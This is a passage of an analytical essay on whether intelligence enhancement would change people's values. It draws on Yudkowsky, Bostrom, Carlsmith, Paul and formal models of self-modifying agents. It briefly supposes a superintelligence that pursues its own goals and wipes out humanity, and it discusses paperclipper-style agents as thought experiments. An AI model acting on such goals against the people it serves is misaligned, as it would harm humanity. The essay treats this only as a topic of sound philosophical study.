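A bigger problem is that people may not be able to foresee how an enhancement will change them. Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent knows how each modification will change it, and they named dropping this assumption as an important next step. *Preference stability* similarly concedes that a less advanced agent might want an improvement that leaves its preferences alone but be unable to tell which one that is. In a harder version of the Gandhi case, the pill makes him far more intelligent and may also change his values in ways he cannot foresee. His wish to preserve his goals gives him a reason to be careful, but it does not help him predict what the pill will do. Besides taking the pill or throwing it away, he could wait for a better-understood one, try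 a small dose, or see what happens to somebody else. But if he is in a hurry or has rivals, he may not have time for these options.

Even with good foresight, a person might find that the only available pill changes other things along with intelligence. How the brain works determines whether a treatment can raise intelligence without changing anything else.

### Brain parts that evolved together

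Yudkowsky argued in his 2009 essay *Growing Up is Hard* that upgrading a brain one part at a time would be hard to do safely. Each part evolved to work with the others as they are now. If a surgeon enlarges one part, the others receive signals of a strength that no ancestor's brain had to handle.

His main example is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition. Children who have it are extremely sociable and lack the usual fear of strangers. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggested that some of the symptoms arise because the frontal cortex is too large in proportion to the rest of the brain, so that its signals, including certain social emotions, dominate. If he is right, altering the proportions of a brain can change what a person is drawn to and what she fears, as well as her abilities. The example is only suggestive, because the syndrome results from the loss of more than two dozen neighbouring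 genes, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of brain proportions. Most people who have it are also intellectually disabled, so it is hard to treat the condition as a model of enhancement.

Readers of the essay replied that living things tolerate disturbance well. Surgeons can transplant kidneys, and many patients recover lost abilities after brain damage because other regions take over. One reader suggested speeding up every part of the brain by the same factor to keep the proportions the same, although another pointed out that a faster brain would still have to learn from events that happen at the old speed. These replies give more reason to think that an altered brain would keep working than that its owner would keep the same values, since a brain can work well while its owner wants different things, as some patients treated with drugs or electrodes have found.

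Yudkowsky was much keener to experiment in *Algernon's Law* (1996), more than a decade before that essay. His law is that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." If a simple mutation could make people much cleverer without drawbacks, it would probably have spread already. Anyone who finds a simple way to do it should therefore expect side effects, though a modern person might be able to live with them.

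He proposed a method that he expected to have such effects. He guessed that particular emotions trigger particular thinking skills: despair helps people find the cause of a failure, and frustration helps them design something better. A surgeon could keep stimulating the part of a child's brain that produces the emotion, and nearby neurons would start to serve the matching skill. He had no experiments to support this and wrote that there was basically no way to predict the side effects. If he was right, a child given constant despair would become brilliant at finding causes by living in something like permanent despair, and it would be surprising if she still cared about the same things.

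### Asking why evolution did not do it first

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Bostrom and Sandberg turned the same worry into a method for choosing between treatments. They ask why, if a proposed enhancement is an improvement, we have not already evolved it, and they accept three kinds of answer.

Conditions have changed since the human brain evolved. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and about 60 percent in newborns. A brain that used more energy was dangerous when food was scarce, and a larger head could kill mother and child at birth. Supermarkets and caesarean sections have greatly reduced both dangers. A treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth in infancy might now be an improvement, even though natural selection never produced it.

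The second answer is that natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, while people want other things. Bostrom and Sandberg compare someone enhancing people for those other ends to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could turn a BMW into a device for collecting rainwater. The third answer is that we have tools and materials that evolution lacked. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution here, because evolution has often achieved with primitive means what engineers still cannot.

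Some treatments, such as caffeine and the drug modafinil, fail the test. They keep people awake for longer, which would be worth the extra energy if sleep only saved energy. But sleep has other functions, which scientists understand poorly, so Bostrom and Sandberg are more wary of reducing sleep than of burning extra calories.

The method is meant for judging whether a treatment is likely to do more good than harm, but it can also give a rough idea of the risk to a person's values. If we lack a trait only because our ancestors could not find enough food to support it, there is no particular reason to expect the trait to change what anyone wants. The risk is greater where people's aims differ from what evolution favoured. For example, a drug might let a mathematician concentrate for months by removing her interest in sex, friends and food. Evolution would not have favoured this, but she might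 still judge the drug an improvement. However, it would work by making her stop wanting things she used to want for their own sake.

### Fifty small steps

A person might accept a long series of treatments, each of which seems harmless. Suppose she has fifty of them, and at each one every value she holds has a 2 percent chance of giving way to a different one. She keeps 98 percent of her values at each step, on average. The share of her original values that she can expect to have at the end is

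0.98^50 ≈ 0.36, or 36 percent.

At every step she would look back at the person she had just been and find almost no difference.

The calculation assumes that the losses are independent and that nobody corrects them. If the same few weak preferences, such as her taste in music, change each time and the rest are firm, she may finish with nearly 98 percent of her values. But if she loses her concern for keeping her values, she will stop taking precautions, and later losses will probably come faster than 2 percent a step.

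Correction helps a lot. If she compares herself with a record after each treatment and can restore half of what she has lost, she loses only 1 percent a step and keeps 0.99^50 ≈ 61 percent after fifty steps. If she can restore nine tenths, she keeps about 90 percent. She would also keep about 90 percent without any correction if she reached her goal in five steps instead of fifty. The danger is therefore greatest for someone who seeks extreme enhancement through many successive changes.

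Whoever checks her should compare her with the person she was before the first treatment. She would always pass a test that required each step to preserve at least 95 percent of the values she had just before it, because she loses only 2 percent at a time. If she had to stop once she had less than 90 percent of her original values, she would stop at the sixth step, since 0.98^6 is a little under 89 percent. By then she may no longer agree with the rule, so it would be safer to let her unenhanced friends enforce it. They would have to judge her by her conduct and her answers to questions, because no instrument can measure what share of somebody's values has survived. The 2 percent figure is invented, and nobody has an estimate of the real one.

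A formal result makes slow decay look worse. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, took the model of Everitt and colleagues and dropped the assumption that the agent always makes the best choice. At the start, their agent may choose an option that is worse than the best by a small amount, ε. By step t, the expected value it is throwing away from then on can be as large as

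min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9, the most an agent can gain is 10. If ε is 0.01, a thousandth of that, the possible loss is about 17 percent of the maximum at step 50 and all of it by step 67. Because the agent discounts the future, a disaster at step 67 has almost no weight in its decision at step 1, so allowing one counts as a very small mistake.

Tětek and colleagues found that errors of knowledge are less dangerous. An agent that always chooses correctly, but whose utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, loses no more than 0.2 out of 10, and the loss does not grow. The agent keeps choosing well by its own standards, so it has no reason to make itself worse.

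People sometimes choose badly and care less about the distant future, so they resemble the agents that can decay. These figures are limits on how bad things could get, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would do so badly. Their model also leaves out anyone who could correct the agent. An enhanced person would have friends, doctors and perhaps courts to correct her, at least while they could still stop her.

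### When the thing she valued turns out not to exist

A person can lose a value without brain damage if her picture of the world no longer includes what she valued. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in a 2011 paper about artificial agents. An agent's goals refer to things in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model in which those things have no counterpart, it can no longer use the old goal to decide what to do.

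Suppose a woman's deepest aim is to please the spirits of her ancestors. She becomes much more intelligent, studies the evidence, and concludes that there are no spirits. No one has tampered with her values, and she would still please the spirits if they existed. She might decide that she had really cared about her family's traditions, and keep up the ceremonies. She might transfer her devotion to her living relatives. Or she might conclude that she had been wasting her time, and spend it on something unrelated, such as sailing.

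De Blanc suggested choosing between such options by looking for the best translation between the old model and the new one. Roughly, the agent matches the states of one model with the states of the other so that its actions have effects as similar as possible in both. It then gives each new state the utility of the old states that correspond to it. If a new state s matches old state A with 70 percent weight and old state B with 30 percent, its utility becomes

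U_new(s) = 0.7·U_old(A) + 0.3·U_old(B).

This works well when the models have much the same structure, for example when a map of a building turns out to be missing a corridor. It works badly for the ancestors, because in the old model her ceremonies mainly pleased the spirits, and nothing in the new model corresponds to that.

Unenhanced people go through this too. Someone who was honest in order to please God and then stops believing has to decide whether honesty matters for some other reason. Her neighbours can often guess the outcome, because many others have made the same change before her. An extremely enhanced person might come to see the world in a way that nobody else has. Suppose she concluded that nobody remains the same person from one year to the next. Her peers would know that she had always wanted to keep her promises, but they would have no earlier cases from which to predict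 how she would now regard them.

### Preferences she could not have imagined

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that you cannot know before some experiences what you will want after them. Tasting a durian fruit for the first time teaches you something that no description could. She argues that having a child does this on a far larger scale and may also change your deepest preferences. Her illustration is a person who has one chance to become a vampire. The person's friends have all done it and say they love it, but they also say that a human cannot understand what it is like.

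Paul's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally in the usual way, a person must assign a value to how each outcome would be for her.
2. She cannot know what it is like to be a vampire until she is one.
3. The change may also give her new preferences, so even an accurate description would not tell her how she will rate it.
4. So she cannot assign the value that the choice requires.

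Paul concluded that people can still choose if their aim is to discover who they will become. If enhancement is an experience of this kind, an enhanced person could not have predicted her later preferences, and her peers could not have learned them by asking her before the treatment.

Elizabeth Harman, another philosopher, replied that people can know an experience will be good for them without knowing what it is like, because others can tell them. This reply is weaker for enhancement. The first strongly enhanced person would have nobody to ask. Later candidates could ask people who were already enhanced, but those people may recommend the change only because it altered their preferences, just as Gandhi would recommend the murder pill after taking it. Paul raised the same problem about the vampires.

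Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, treats a person's later preferences as another thing she is uncertain about. Suppose a woman thinks the treatment has a 70 percent chance of leaving her values alone, an outcome she rates at +20, and a 30 percent chance of changing them, which she now rates at −50. The expected value is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 50 = −1, so she should refuse, though only narrowly. But if her values changed, her later self might also rate the result at +20. Pettigrew argues that a person should give some weight to the preferences of her other selves. If she weights her later self equally with her present one, the outcome in which her values change averages −15 instead of −50. The expected value rises to 9.5, and she should accept.

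His approach makes the choice possible, but the answer depends heavily on the weights, and Gandhi's present and later selves will not agree on them. Gandhi gives his later self no weight. If he gave it half, a later self who was happy enough to be a murderer could outweigh his present objection to becoming one.

Peers can predict someone's preferences without imagining what it is like to be her. People without children can predict fairly well that new parents will go out less and worry about schools, because they have watched it happen to their friends. Paul's argument therefore applies most strongly to the first few enhanced people. Once there had been several hundred, peers could base their predictions on how those people had changed. Even the first person to receive a strong enhancement would not be wholly unpredictable, because many people already have an IQ of 130 or 150 and anyone can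 observe what they want. But those people have been intelligent all their lives, and may be a poor guide to someone who becomes so at forty.

### Has value drift kept human intelligence down?

In 2023 a forum writer who uses the name bhauth conjectured that value drift has limited human intelligence. Natural selection gave people wants that usually led to surviving children. On this view, a more powerful brain is more likely to develop aims that don't have that result, and once brains reached a certain level, any further gain in ability meant fewer descendants on balance.

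*Algernon's Law* contains a similar idea about willpower. People can override hunger or lust to pursue a goal they have reasoned their way to, but natural selection could not ensure that such goals would lead to children. Yudkowsky suggested that this is why people have limited mental energy, and why they get bored and burn out when they put all their effort into one project.

Both ideas are plausible, but both were devised to explain facts already known, and other explanations have more evidence behind them. Bostrom and Sandberg's figures on the brain's energy use come from measurements, and the tight fit of a baby's head through the pelvis can be observed directly. These constraints could have stopped larger brains from evolving even if intelligent people had cared only about having descendants. To support the conjecture, researchers would have to show that more intelligent people had fewer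 surviving children in conditions like those in which humans evolved, and that they did so because of what they wanted. Modern birth rates are not evidence of this, because contraception and twenty years of schooling are too recent to have affected how the brain evolved.

Even if the conjecture is right, it suggests at most that very intelligent people would have aims other than reproduction. A woman who delays having children to finish a doctorate has departed from what natural selection favoured, but she may be doing what she has wanted since she was twelve. The conjecture gives no reason to think that an adult who became more intelligent would abandon her earlier aims.

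### Telling drift from learning

Some changes in what a person wants are improvements by her own standards. Suppose an enhanced person gives up fishing because she has studied the nervous systems of fish and now believes that they suffer. She always wanted to avoid causing needless pain, and her earlier self would probably have given up fishing too if she had seen the same evidence and had time to think about it. Now suppose she stops visiting her sick brother because the treatment has left her bored by other people's troubles. Her earlier self would have been appalled. Only the second change is value drift, which means a change that the earlier person did not choose and would not endorse.

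If enhancement changes a person's values, asking her whether she approves of the change doesn't help, because she would approve whether or not it was an improvement. Her friends have to work out what she would have said before the enhancement, which gets harder as the gap in intelligence grows. She may have been persuaded by an argument that her earlier self could not have followed. Even if her earlier self would have agreed, that would not prove the change was for the better, because a sufficiently clever speaker might have talked her into almost anything.

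Forbidding all change in values would also be unsafe. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent that learns what is valuable by revising its utility function will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns, because it judges every revision by its current function. A cruel man who enhanced himself and kept his values unchanged would stay cruel. His peers would find his values easy to predict but would have more to fear from him than before.

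One partial answer is for a person to approve how her values may change, instead of which values she may end up with. Before the treatment, she could write down that she accepts changes she reaches through evidence and argument, and rejects any that appear within weeks of an operation and that she can't explain. She could add examples, such as losing interest in her brother, and leave the document with friends who have the authority to halt further treatment. They could then compare her with a record that her later self had no chance to revise. They would still miss any change she defended with a good enough argument, and she would be better than they are at producing arguments.

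## Do the values of different people converge or diverge as intelligence grows?

Suppose twenty adults from different countries receive the same extreme enhancement, and ten years later none of them wants quite what they wanted before. If all twenty have arrived at similar values, those values are a good guide to what a twenty-first enhanced person will want, even if nobody unenhanced can follow her reasoning. If their values have diverged, knowing one of them well won't help much in predicting what another will want.

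Enhanced people would be easier to predict if their values converged, but that would not make them safe, because all twenty might agree that their peers' lives matter very little.

### Reason as a guide to morality

Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. If careful thought can discover such facts, more intelligent people should discover more of them. On this view, two enhanced people who have never met could reach the same conclusion about whether to eat animals, just as two mathematicians can prove the same theorem independently.

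A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit makes it more plausible that reason can correct a desire. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains much as everyone does, but he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, even though he has no false beliefs about how much the agony will hurt. Most people still feel that he is making some kind of mistake, because the day of the week has nothing to do with how bad a pain is. If a more intelligent version of him would notice this and start to care about pain on Tuesdays, intelligence can change what people want for its own sake, as well as how they pursue it.

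The writer C. S. Lewis thought that cultures and religions all over the world had recognised the same natural law, which he called the Tao, and he collected quotations from many of them to illustrate it. But societies could have arrived at similar rules without anybody perceiving a moral fact, because societies that punish theft and reward loyalty hold together better than those that don't.

Moral realism also needs the assumption that knowing what is right makes a person want to do it before it implies that people's values will converge. A burglar can sincerely agree that burglary is wrong and still break into another house the next night. If the assumption is false, enhanced people might all agree about what is right and be no more inclined than anyone else to do it.

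### How Yudkowsky gave up "supermorality"

As a teenager, Yudkowsky concluded that superintelligence would necessarily imply "supermorality". In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls that his parents kept telling him experience mattered more than intelligence, which convinced him that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. He had built his own code of ethics by thinking. He also noted that nobody could explain to a chimpanzee the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

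By 1997 Yudkowsky had an argument for building a superintelligence as soon as possible, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so this possibility favours no choice over any other. If life does have a meaning, humans have failed for thousands of years to work out what it is, so they need a superintelligence to tell them. In his view, anyone who objected that the machine might wipe out humanity had to be claiming either that wiping out humanity was right or that nothing was right. He writes in *Could Anything Be Right?* that at the time he thought killing people was probably wrong but would not say he knew it.

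Yudkowsky later traced the error to his unnoticed assumption that an argument able to compel any mind would be what humans mean by "right". But there may be no argument that compels every mind. In that case, a superintelligence would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, and the people who had objected to being wiped out would have been justified.

Yudkowsky recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that his doubts began in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people would rather not be killed even if life had no meaning. Brian Atkins, who was paying for his work, was probably one of them. Yudkowsky meant only to allow for the possibility that life had no meaning by designing a fallback morality for the machine. But he had to specify its goals in detail instead of relying on the machine to discover them, and morality began to seem less mysterious to him. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*,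 he dates his full change of mind to when he imagined a bare optimization process, which steers the world toward an outcome without being anything like a human mind.

This story shows how easily a clever person can mistake the uses of intelligence for goodness. Someone who understands the Prisoner's Dilemma sees why two people gain by keeping an agreement, and she can use the same understanding to work out when she could break one without being caught. The story is not evidence against moral realism, since a realist could reject the 1997 argument too.

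One reader of *My Childhood Death Spiral* answered the line about supermorality with "Thought the cow, as a bolt plunged into its brain." People are far more intelligent than cows, and they use that intelligence to breed and eat them. Another reader replied that people will outlaw slaughter once they invent a way to make steak without it. If he is right, intelligence will help cows by making it easier to spare them, even if people care about them no more than before.

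### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated the case against supermorality in general terms. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis resembles David Hume's eighteenth-century view that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but reason alone cannot make them want anything. For example, someone who knows that a bridge is about to collapse will stay off it only if they want to live.

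The "almost" matters a little, because a very simple mind could not have the goal of proving a theorem it could not represent. Bostrom also notes that the thesis is about which combinations are logically possible and does not imply that anyone could easily build a mind with a goal they chose.

The thesis that intelligence and values can vary independently is about possible minds, so we can't infer much from it about what actual people will be like. Height and native language can also vary independently, but we can still guess that a tall man from a village in Iceland probably speaks Icelandic. The thesis allows for a genius who wants only to count blades of grass, but it doesn't imply that treatment would turn any human being into one.

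The orthogonality thesis implies that greater intelligence does not guarantee that people's values will converge, but it leaves open whether they will converge, diverge or stay the same. If intelligence had no effect on final goals, for example, twenty enhanced people would differ from one another exactly as much as they had before, and their old friends would still know what each of them wanted.

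Some philosophers object that the thesis defines intelligence too narrowly, as skill at choosing the means to a goal. If intelligence includes the ability to question one's own goals, the man who ignores Tuesdays is less intelligent than he could be, and some combinations of great intelligence and silly goals become impossible. But redefining the word will not help anyone predict what an enhanced person will want. Her peers would need to know whether a treatment that improves her reasoning also makes her re-examine her goals, and they could not learn that from a rise in her IQ score.

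### What people already have in common

Values could converge even if there are no moral facts, because enhanced people would still be human, and humans have much in common. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, wrote that human psychology contains hundreds of drives. People almost everywhere enjoy sweet food, resent unfairness and want others to think well of them. A treatment that raised only intelligence would leave these drives in place.

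Yudkowsky also gave reasons to think that people who reasoned better would disagree less. Some disputes come from errors of fact. Two parents who quarrel over vaccinating their daughter may both want her to be healthy, and they will stop quarrelling if they both learn what the vaccine does. Other disputes come from bad solutions to a shared problem, or from impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that wishes based on goodwill reinforce each other, while those based on hatred cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone.

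But people can have the same drive and still be opponents. Suppose each of two brothers wants the family farm for himself. Their values are alike, but no amount of learning will reconcile their wishes, because each wish refers to the person who has it. Higher intelligence might help the brothers find a bargain, or make each better at cheating the other. Many human values are partial in this way, since most people care more about their own children, friends and country than about other people's.

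People might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky worried that only 20 percent of humanity might care about kindness, even after a great deal of reflection. The other 80 percent would look after themselves, but they might support a rule letting anyone who owns a computer do whatever they like inside it, including creating and torturing conscious beings, since the rule wouldn't harm them. He considered this a real possibility, and his only evidence that most people are better than that was intuition, which he described as worthless reasoning.

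### Are other people "paperclippers"?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) why the usual arguments against trusting an AI with slightly wrong values do not also apply to other humans. He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. For example, if a very powerful agent shared every human value except the dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with one perfect experience repeated forever. Writers on AI call an agent whose ideal world would be worthless to you a "paperclipper", after an imaginary machine that turns everything into paperclips.

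With its premises written out, the argument that Carlsmith explores is this:

1. If an agent reshapes the whole world to suit values slightly different from yours, the result will be worth almost nothing to you.
2. This holds for any agent, human or machine, and for any difference in values, however small.
3. Human beings have different values from one another.
4. Reflection will not remove these differences.
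5. So most people would be paperclippers to one another if they had unlimited power.

Carlsmith supports the third step by citing his own friends as an example. Some of them would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with wonderful experiences in a simulated world, both of which Yudkowsky lists among the ways to destroy everything of value.

The fourth step borrows an argument that Yudkowsky and Soares use about AI. False beliefs get corrected because they lead to failed predictions, but final values get no such correction. A person who removes the contradictions from what she wants is limited only by consistency and by the values she started with, so two people can both do this perfectly and end up with very different values. Carlsmith grants that humans start out much closer to each other than to a machine. But he asks how close they would have to start in order to converge, and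 he says that those who expect convergence are relying on a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended.

He gives the example of two schools of utilitarians. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Members of both schools think in similar ways, write for the same blogs and would agree about nearly every charity. With unlimited power, though, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

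Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area. The lines share a track for many stops, so it makes no difference which one you take. Then they split and end up on opposite sides of the map. Moral systems agree about stealing from the poor because people built them all to fit the same everyday judgements. Those judgements don't cover questions like what to do with a galaxy, so the systems can give very different answers there.

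Taken to its conclusion, the argument would turn you against your own future self, who may no longer have exactly your values after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith does not believe this conclusion, and he says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks that many of the argument's premises are questionable, including the fragility of value, whose defenders need to say much more about when and why similar values diverge. He cites the researcher Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples of slightly different values are rather special cases, since removing boredom or consciousness altogether is not a small change. Carlsmith also expects that a great many people, given that kind of power, would create a far better future than one filled with paperclips.

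Carlsmith's deeper reservation is about the test itself, which judges a person's values by how much you would like a universe that they alone had rearranged without limit or resistance. People have never had to pass such a test to be good neighbours. Those with different values live together partly because laws, rivals and mutual need restrain them. But he does not conclude that a balance of power is enough, since a world of evenly matched agents who all want worthless things would still be worthless.

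A commenter on the essay extended the objection, arguing that if adding people with different values made you worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. He doubted that he would be better off among 800 million people than among 8 billion, even though he would have a larger share of the world's power. He made an exception for newcomers who band together against everyone else.

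### How far apart similar values pull

The first step of the argument depends on extremal Goodhart, the claim that two standards that agree in ordinary cases can disagree when someone pursues one to an extreme. It is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. A simple calculation shows when similar values would diverge.

Anna and Ben each rate a set of options on a scale where the average option scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Their ratings have a correlation of 0.9 and are jointly normal, which means that both follow the bell curve and the relation between them is the same for excellent options as for mediocre ones. Anna picks her favourite out of n options. Write m for the score that the best of n options can be expected to get from the person choosing it. Then:

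- Ben's expected rating of Anna's choice is 0.9·m.
- Ben's expected rating of his own favourite is m.
- So Ben's expected loss from letting Anna choose is (1 − 0.9)·m.

For 1,000 options, m is about 3.24, so Ben loses about 0.32 standard deviations. For a billion options, m is about 6.09 and he loses about 0.61. His loss less than doubles when Anna searches a million times as many options. He should still want her to search the larger set, because he can expect to rate her choice at 5.48 instead of 2.92.

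Under these assumptions, slightly different values do very little harm. The alarming version of extremal Goodhart happens only if the correlation fails among extreme options. Suppose that Anna's and Ben's ratings correlate at 0.9 across 1,000 familiar options, but that the rest of the billion options are so strange that the two sets of ratings are unrelated. Anna's favourite will almost certainly be a strange option, since the chance that it is familiar is one in a million. Ben can expect to rate it at 0, the same as an option chosen at random. He would have been much better off if Anna had considered only the familiar options. A score of 0 would be catastrophic if most of the strange options are things like lifeless arrangements of matter.

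Nobody knows which of these calculations better describes people, because ratings of familiar options cannot show how people would rate options nobody has imagined. Shared drives are some reason to hope that Anna and Ben would react similarly to many new things, but Alexander's train lines are a reason to doubt it.

The size of the enhancement probably matters a lot here. A strongly enhanced mayor would mostly choose among policies that other towns have tried, and her peers already know roughly how much they agree with her about such policies. An extremely enhanced person could find options that nobody has experience with, so even a lifelong friend would have no record of agreement about them.

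### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky made an early proposal for what a very powerful AI should do. The AI would work out people's extrapolated values, meaning what they would value if they knew more, thought better and reflected longer. It would then act where those values agreed. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred wants box A in one sense, but he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

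Most cases are harder, and Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how hard they are:

- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. If chance events give you a 30 percent probability of wanting a banana tomorrow, no amount of knowledge about you will settle the question today.
- Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself. You might refuse a banana if you were offered one and complain if you were not.
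- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now. At a short distance you would agree as soon as you heard it. At a medium distance you would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious. At a long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky called these measures ad hoc, gave no units for them, and expected to replace them. They still help separate two difficulties that an enhanced person's peers might face. If her values have a large spread, nobody can forecast them. If they have a small spread and a long distance, peers could forecast them accurately without understanding them, as sailors predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them.

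He imagined that humanity's distant future selves had an 80 percent chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons that nobody today could grasp. He thought this was probably a reason to stop people today from destroying the cheesecakes they had, but not a good reason to fill their lives with cheesecake. In general, he wanted the AI to heed a "no" from distant future selves more readily than a "yes". Peers could likewise take enhanced people's unexplained warnings seriously, but wait for an explanation before carrying out their projects. A dishonest person could still abuse this rule by giving false warnings about anything she wanted to stop.

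Yudkowsky wanted a machine to calculate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together". Enhancement would help living people meet the first two conditions, but neither an implant nor an edited gene supplies the other two.

### Growing up together or apart

Yudkowsky used "together" to mean that the AI should model how people would develop among others, not who each would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. People change one another's minds throughout their lives, and some of that influence makes them kinder. If he is right, whether enhanced people diverge depends partly on whether they develop in contact with one another.

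A toy model shows how much contact could matter. Treat a person's values as a point in a space with many dimensions, and suppose that every year the point moves by one unit in a random direction. Two enhanced people start at the same point. If they never meet, the typical distance between them after t years is √(2t), which is 10 units after 50 years and keeps growing. If they talk, and each year the talking closes a tenth of the gap that was there at the start of the year, the distance levels off at about

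√(2 / (1 − 0.9²)) ≈ 3.2 units.

However, the point midway between them wanders just as far as it would have without contact, and after 50 years it is typically 5 units from where they started. Talking to each other keeps the two enhanced people close together, but they stay close to their peers only if the peers take part in the conversation and can influence it. A colony of enhanced people who spoke only to one another might live in harmony while becoming increasingly strange to everyone else.

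Critics think Yudkowsky assumes away the problem with his clause about growing up together. A contributor to the forum discussion *CEV* argued that the clause only hides the difficulty, because people's wishes become harder to reconcile the further one extrapolates them. He would first find out what humanity agrees on now and extrapolate only that. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game would eventually die out. They are the same species with much the same drives, so the contrast shows how much people's aims depend on the society they grow up in. It also fits Yudkowsky's view fairly well, since nobody would expect people from such different societies to agree until they had spent a long time together.

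Contact would make enhanced people more like one another, but it could make the group as a whole harder to forecast. Yudkowsky suggested that forecasting what a whole population would want might be easier than forecasting one person, because individual quirks average out. Suppose that each of 1,000 enhanced people has an 80 percent chance of coming to support some rule. If they decide independently, the share who support it will fall between 77.5 and 82.5 percent about 19 times out of 20. But people who grow up together influence one another, and if they all follow the same few persuasive friends, support could end up near 100 percent or near zero.

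### Moral change since 1800

History is a partial test, because whole societies have had two centuries to learn more and think longer. Yudkowsky imagined how Americans of 1800 would see the America of 2000. Abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a mistake if it led there. Over the same period, people in many countries extended moral concern to more kinds of people, accepted more equality and gave religion less authority.

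Yudkowsky reads this as moral learning. He thinks humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly, and he expects later generations to be horrified by something people now regard as normal. Part of the change does look like learning. Some defenders of slavery falsely claimed that enslaved people were incapable of governing their own lives. A man who believed this, but already thought that anyone capable of self-government should be free, could have turned against slavery when he learned the claim was false, without changing his final values.

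Others read the same history as value drift. By the standards of almost any earlier society, the present is in many ways a moral disaster. People today see progress because they judge the past by their own values, and they would see it whatever values they had ended up with. On this view, nobody can test the claim that humanity has been learning, because nobody can rerun history to find out what the people of 1800 would have concluded with more time to reflect, and there is no standard for moral progress that is independent of everybody's values.

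The sceptics are right that present approval proves nothing, but parts of the record can still be tested. Historians can check which old practices rested on factual claims later shown to be false. Where a practice rested on profit or conquest, they can ask whether its defenders changed their minds or were defeated. They will probably find that some changes in values came from learning and others did not.

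A third explanation is that people's values changed because their circumstances did. A society that depends on factories, science and foreign trade cannot run on feudal loyalties, so its members came to value other things. If this explains most of the change, anyone predicting what enhanced people will value should study how they live and whom they depend on, as well as how intelligent they are.

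The historical record is weak evidence about how intelligence affects values. People in 2000 were born with much the same brains as people in 1800, but they had more knowledge and wealth, and far more contact with strangers. Different countries had also traded with, conquered and read one another for centuries, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached similar values independently.

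### When people can edit what they want

The drives that people are born with hardly changed during those two centuries. Genetic engineering, new drugs and devices connected to the brain might eventually let people change those drives. They could use these tools to become less cruel or to lose their hostility to outsiders, which many would consider an improvement. Each change would also affect which changes they wanted next.

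Some writers think that advanced AI would strengthen this loop even if it did exactly what people wanted. The AI would study people's wishes and help to fulfil them, and that help would change the wishes. Those wishes might settle down, or swing back and forth as fashions do. They might also keep moving further in one direction, as when everyone tries to be a little more devout than their neighbours, or wander indefinitely. Each generation could sincerely approve of the next step even if the last generation shared almost nothing with the first.

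One reply is that sensible people would protect their final values, as Gandhi does, and that an AI that understood the danger would advise them to. But they would first have to tell it which of their wants were final, and few people know. They might also protect bad values. If the slaveholders of 1800 could have made their own and their children's values permanent, they might have done so.

Divergence could offer some protection. If separate communities changed in different directions, anything people value today would have a better chance of surviving in at least one of them, and no single mistake could destroy everything. But their neighbours would find them harder to predict than a single community that had changed together.

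## Experiments in which people of unequal ability predict and cooperate with one another

People already differ in intelligence, so researchers can test part of the question without enhancing anyone. Economists have had students of unequal ability play games for money, and computer scientists have trained programs to predict the moves of chess players at different levels of skill. Everyone in these studies knows roughly what the players want, because the experimenter sets the payoffs or the rules of chess determine who wins. The results therefore show how well people predict one another's plans, but very little about whether they could work out what somebody values.

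The gaps in ability are also modest. The economists mostly split a group of students into a more able and a less able half. On a bell curve, the averages of the two halves are about 1.6 standard deviations apart. That would be 24 IQ points in the general population, and probably fewer among university students, who are more alike in ability. The smallest strong enhancement is larger, at 30 points.

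### Guessing how far other people will think

In the number-guessing game, three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to 70 percent of the average wins a prize. A player who expects an average of 50 should choose about 35. If she expects the others to choose 35 by the same reasoning, she should choose about 25, and if she expects them to choose 25, she should choose about 17. Repeating this reasoning eventually leads to 0. Everyone choosing 0 is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which no player could gain by changing only her own.

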